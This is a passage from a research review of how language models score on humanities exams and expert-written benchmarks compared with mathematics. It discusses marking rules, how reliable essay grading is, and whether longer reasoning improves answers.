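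German examination law requires something close to the most lenient rule. According to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and programs grade law exams, an examiner may not penalise a candidate again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on such follow-on errors. These errors could also be a problem in BLUEX v2, the written Brazilian exams, where Santos and colleagues derive their equally weighted points from the official answers. If the judge withheld points for figures that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake, that would explain some of the remaining mathematics gap.

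To see how large the effect of marking could be, suppose a model gets each of the five elements right with probability p in both subjects, independently of the others. An essay marked point by point earns a fraction p of the marks on average, while a calculation marked only on its final answer is right only if all five elements are, which has probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each element right | Essay | Calculation | Gap (points) |
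|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 47 |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 31 |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 4 |

A model that is equally good at both subjects would have a gap of 47 points at the lowest level and 4 at the highest. Some of the narrowing since 2023 could therefore come from general improvement rather than from special progress in mathematics.

But partial credit can't be the main cause of the old gap, because the widest gap was on ENEM, which is multiple choice in both subjects. History questions there still have an advantage, because they often depend on one fact or one reading of a passage, while a calculation depends on several steps. Human candidates also face these marking rules, and on the Chinese and Vietnamese exams described earlier they did at least as well in mathematics as in history.

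### How much does an essay mark measure?

Essays can get high marks despite serious faults. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 2023 to 2025 history papers of the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. The papers combine short questions about historical sources with an essay of at least 600 words. The researchers followed the official marking scheme, and an experienced Matura examiner cross-checked the scores. The exam is hard for Polish candidates, who averaged 44.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%.

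Some essay topics called for an argument against the statement in the question, but models tended to agree with it anyway. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. Essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15 when they took the wrong side and 14.69 when they took the right one. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay task rewards fluency more than historical thinking.

The short questions separated the models better. One of the hardest was to identify the oldest of three documents. Most models recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order, often because they dated documents by the events they describe instead of by when they were written. Six of the eight models also did worse on Polish history than on world history, by 2.3 to 10.8 points.

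Experts also disagree about essays far more than about calculations. In a 1968 experiment that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58 out of a perfect 1, while the reliability of all 17 professors' average grades was 0.96. In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. A gap of a few points between history and mathematics scores is therefore hard to interpret unless several people mark each essay.

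Markers may also treat an answer differently if they know that a machine wrote it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) guards against this well. Human candidates wrote essays by hand for a Thai bar exam, and the researchers copied the answers of eight models into the same kind of booklet and shuffled them in with the rest. The three examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models.

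### Tests that specialists wrote

Scores are much lower when scholars write the questions. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected Chinese officials for some 1,300 years. One question asks how the Qing dynasty's searches at the entrance prevented cheating. The historians also wrote 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each answer met them.

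Qwen3-235B had the best score on the three main tasks, which cover terms, facts and historical reasoning, with 28.1 out of 100. These scores depend heavily on detail, since 59% of the criteria concern the selection and organisation of facts. No model met more than about a quarter of those criteria. An answer can be sound and still omit most of what a specialist would include.

In a comparison of the models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, the historians who could consult books did far better on terms and facts, but the best models were competitive on historical reasoning and on writing an examination essay in the classical style. This contradicts the common idea that models know the facts but can't interpret them.

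Literary analysis has also proved hard. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 open questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, with an ideal answer for each. Six of these experts graded the answers of 17 models on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. The 17 models averaged 35.1% on the literary questions and 45.3% on logic, though both averages include two models that had only been pretrained and scored under 3% on the whole test.

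Many questions contain a trap. One quotes Othello calling Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. Othello does not yet suspect anything, and "wretch" is a term of endearment here. Another question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot and asks for an analysis of the change. All 17 models scored zero on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged a second set of answers and rated the literary ones 83.7% for relevance but only 27.6% for covering the points in the ideal answer. The ideal answer is one scholar's view, so another scholar might also miss some of its points. The scores rank the models well, but they don't show how far the models are from expert level.

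Models do better when a literary question has a definite answer. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models the full text of a literary work and a passage of criticism with a quotation missing, and asked them to supply the quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% of the 292 examples right, more than human experts did, while the best open-weight model got 29.1%.

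### Does longer reasoning help?

In most of the direct comparisons, longer reasoning makes little difference to humanities answers. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) tested two families of open models on exam questions with images, giving them ten attempts at each question. Thinking raised overall accuracy at every model size. The gains were clearest in subjects such as physics, mathematics and chemistry, and there was no systematic gain in literature, history, art or music. The subject scores are relative to the other models tested, so they show which version did better but not by how many points.

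Scores on two of the specialist tests are also mixed. The first three rows of the table come from the Chinese history test and the last two from the LALA benchmark.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B, Instruct and Reasoning versions | 34.9 | 29.7 |

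R1's gain of 8.6 points over V3 is the largest. About a third of the LALA questions involve logic, which may explain part of the gain, and it shrank to 3.5 points when GPT-5.6 Sol judged answers to reworded questions. Ministral's fall is harder to interpret because more than a third of the Reasoning version's attempts in the reworded test produced no readable answer. On the questions it did answer, it scored 29.8%, slightly ahead of the Instruct version's 28.3%.

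In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in philosophy and related fields. They rated 951 critiques of arguments by hand and tested whether models ranked the critiques in the same order. In ten pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking reduced the ranking error in six, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. All the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. GPT-5 and o3-pro, both reasoning models, still had the lowest errors overall, but this may reflect their general strength.

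One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rejected this almost completely, because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's moral belief, and reporting a belief is not making a moral claim. The better objection is that the second premise makes the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 out of 1 in a long analysis under nine headings, which repeated the mistake several times without testing it. In a calculation, the model could have checked its result by putting it back into the original equation, but there was no equivalent check here.

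Some studies find that models do worse when they write out their reasoning. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), models predicted which of two short stories had received more votes from readers on Reddit. Models trained for the task reached 78% accuracy, but only 72% if they wrote out their reasoning first. Ferdinan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that written reasoning often lowers performance on literary tasks. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the models learned to reason from GPT-4.1's explanations, which may have been poor. Predicting votes is also not literary analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, reached 73%, but all the untrained models explained their choices first, so the study can't show whether explaining lowered their accuracy.

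*LitVISTA* (2026), which tested how models represent the structure of stories, found that thinking helped GPT-5.1 considerably overall but made it worse at one part of the task. For DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mostly lowered the scores or made them less stable.

Other results favour reasoning. Ferdinan and colleagues report that R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than conventional models on open questions from Swiss law exams. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, reports that a chain of thought helped the larger models on a test of ancient Chinese. R1 also made large gains over V3 in philosophy and law on SuperGPQA. Answering legal questions requires applying rules to facts in several steps, so it is more like calculation than recalling a novel's plot is.

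### Why might reasoning help less?

One explanation is that the models lack knowledge, which thinking can't supply. The Chinese history test supports this, since the models fell furthest behind the historians on facts. So does the Matura, where the weaker models lost the most marks on Polish topics. If so, giving the models the relevant sources should raise their scores and make thinking more helpful. Gao and colleagues added retrieved documents to the history questions, but this helped little, which they blame on the lack of good ancient sources in the collection they searched. A better experiment would give the models the passages the historians used to write their answers, and test them with thinking on and off.

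Another possibility is that many humanities questions have no single answer that a model can check its reasoning against, as in the Aunt Dahlia example. Researchers could test this by asking two questions about the same text, one with a definite answer, such as which document is the oldest, and one that asks for an interpretation. If the missing check is the problem, thinking should help more with the definite question. The interpretive question would need more than one ideal answer. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes collecting several human answers to questions such as why a passage is ironic, and judging an unexpected reading against the text. Existing tests often avoid this difficulty. For example, the historians who wrote the Chinese examination questions discarded those that were too subjective or contested for stable marking criteria.

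The cause could also be training. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that models learn to think mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophical arguments. The earlier experiment that added law and humanities questions to a small model's training mildly supports this, because the mixture improved the law score more than the mathematics score. A stronger test would train copies of one base model on the same amount of material, with and without humanities questions that have marking criteria written by experts. If training is the cause, thinking should improve answers to new humanities questions only in the copy trained on humanities questions.

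*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) describes a test of whether training on checkable answers harms models by pushing them towards the strictly logical reading of a sentence. In everyday speech, "some students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did, but logically it is still true if all of them passed. The test compares a model's readings at successive stages of training, with and without deliberation. If the shift towards the logical reading appears when reinforcement learning begins, the training is the likely cause. If the model reads the sentence literally only when it thinks at length, the cause is the thinking.
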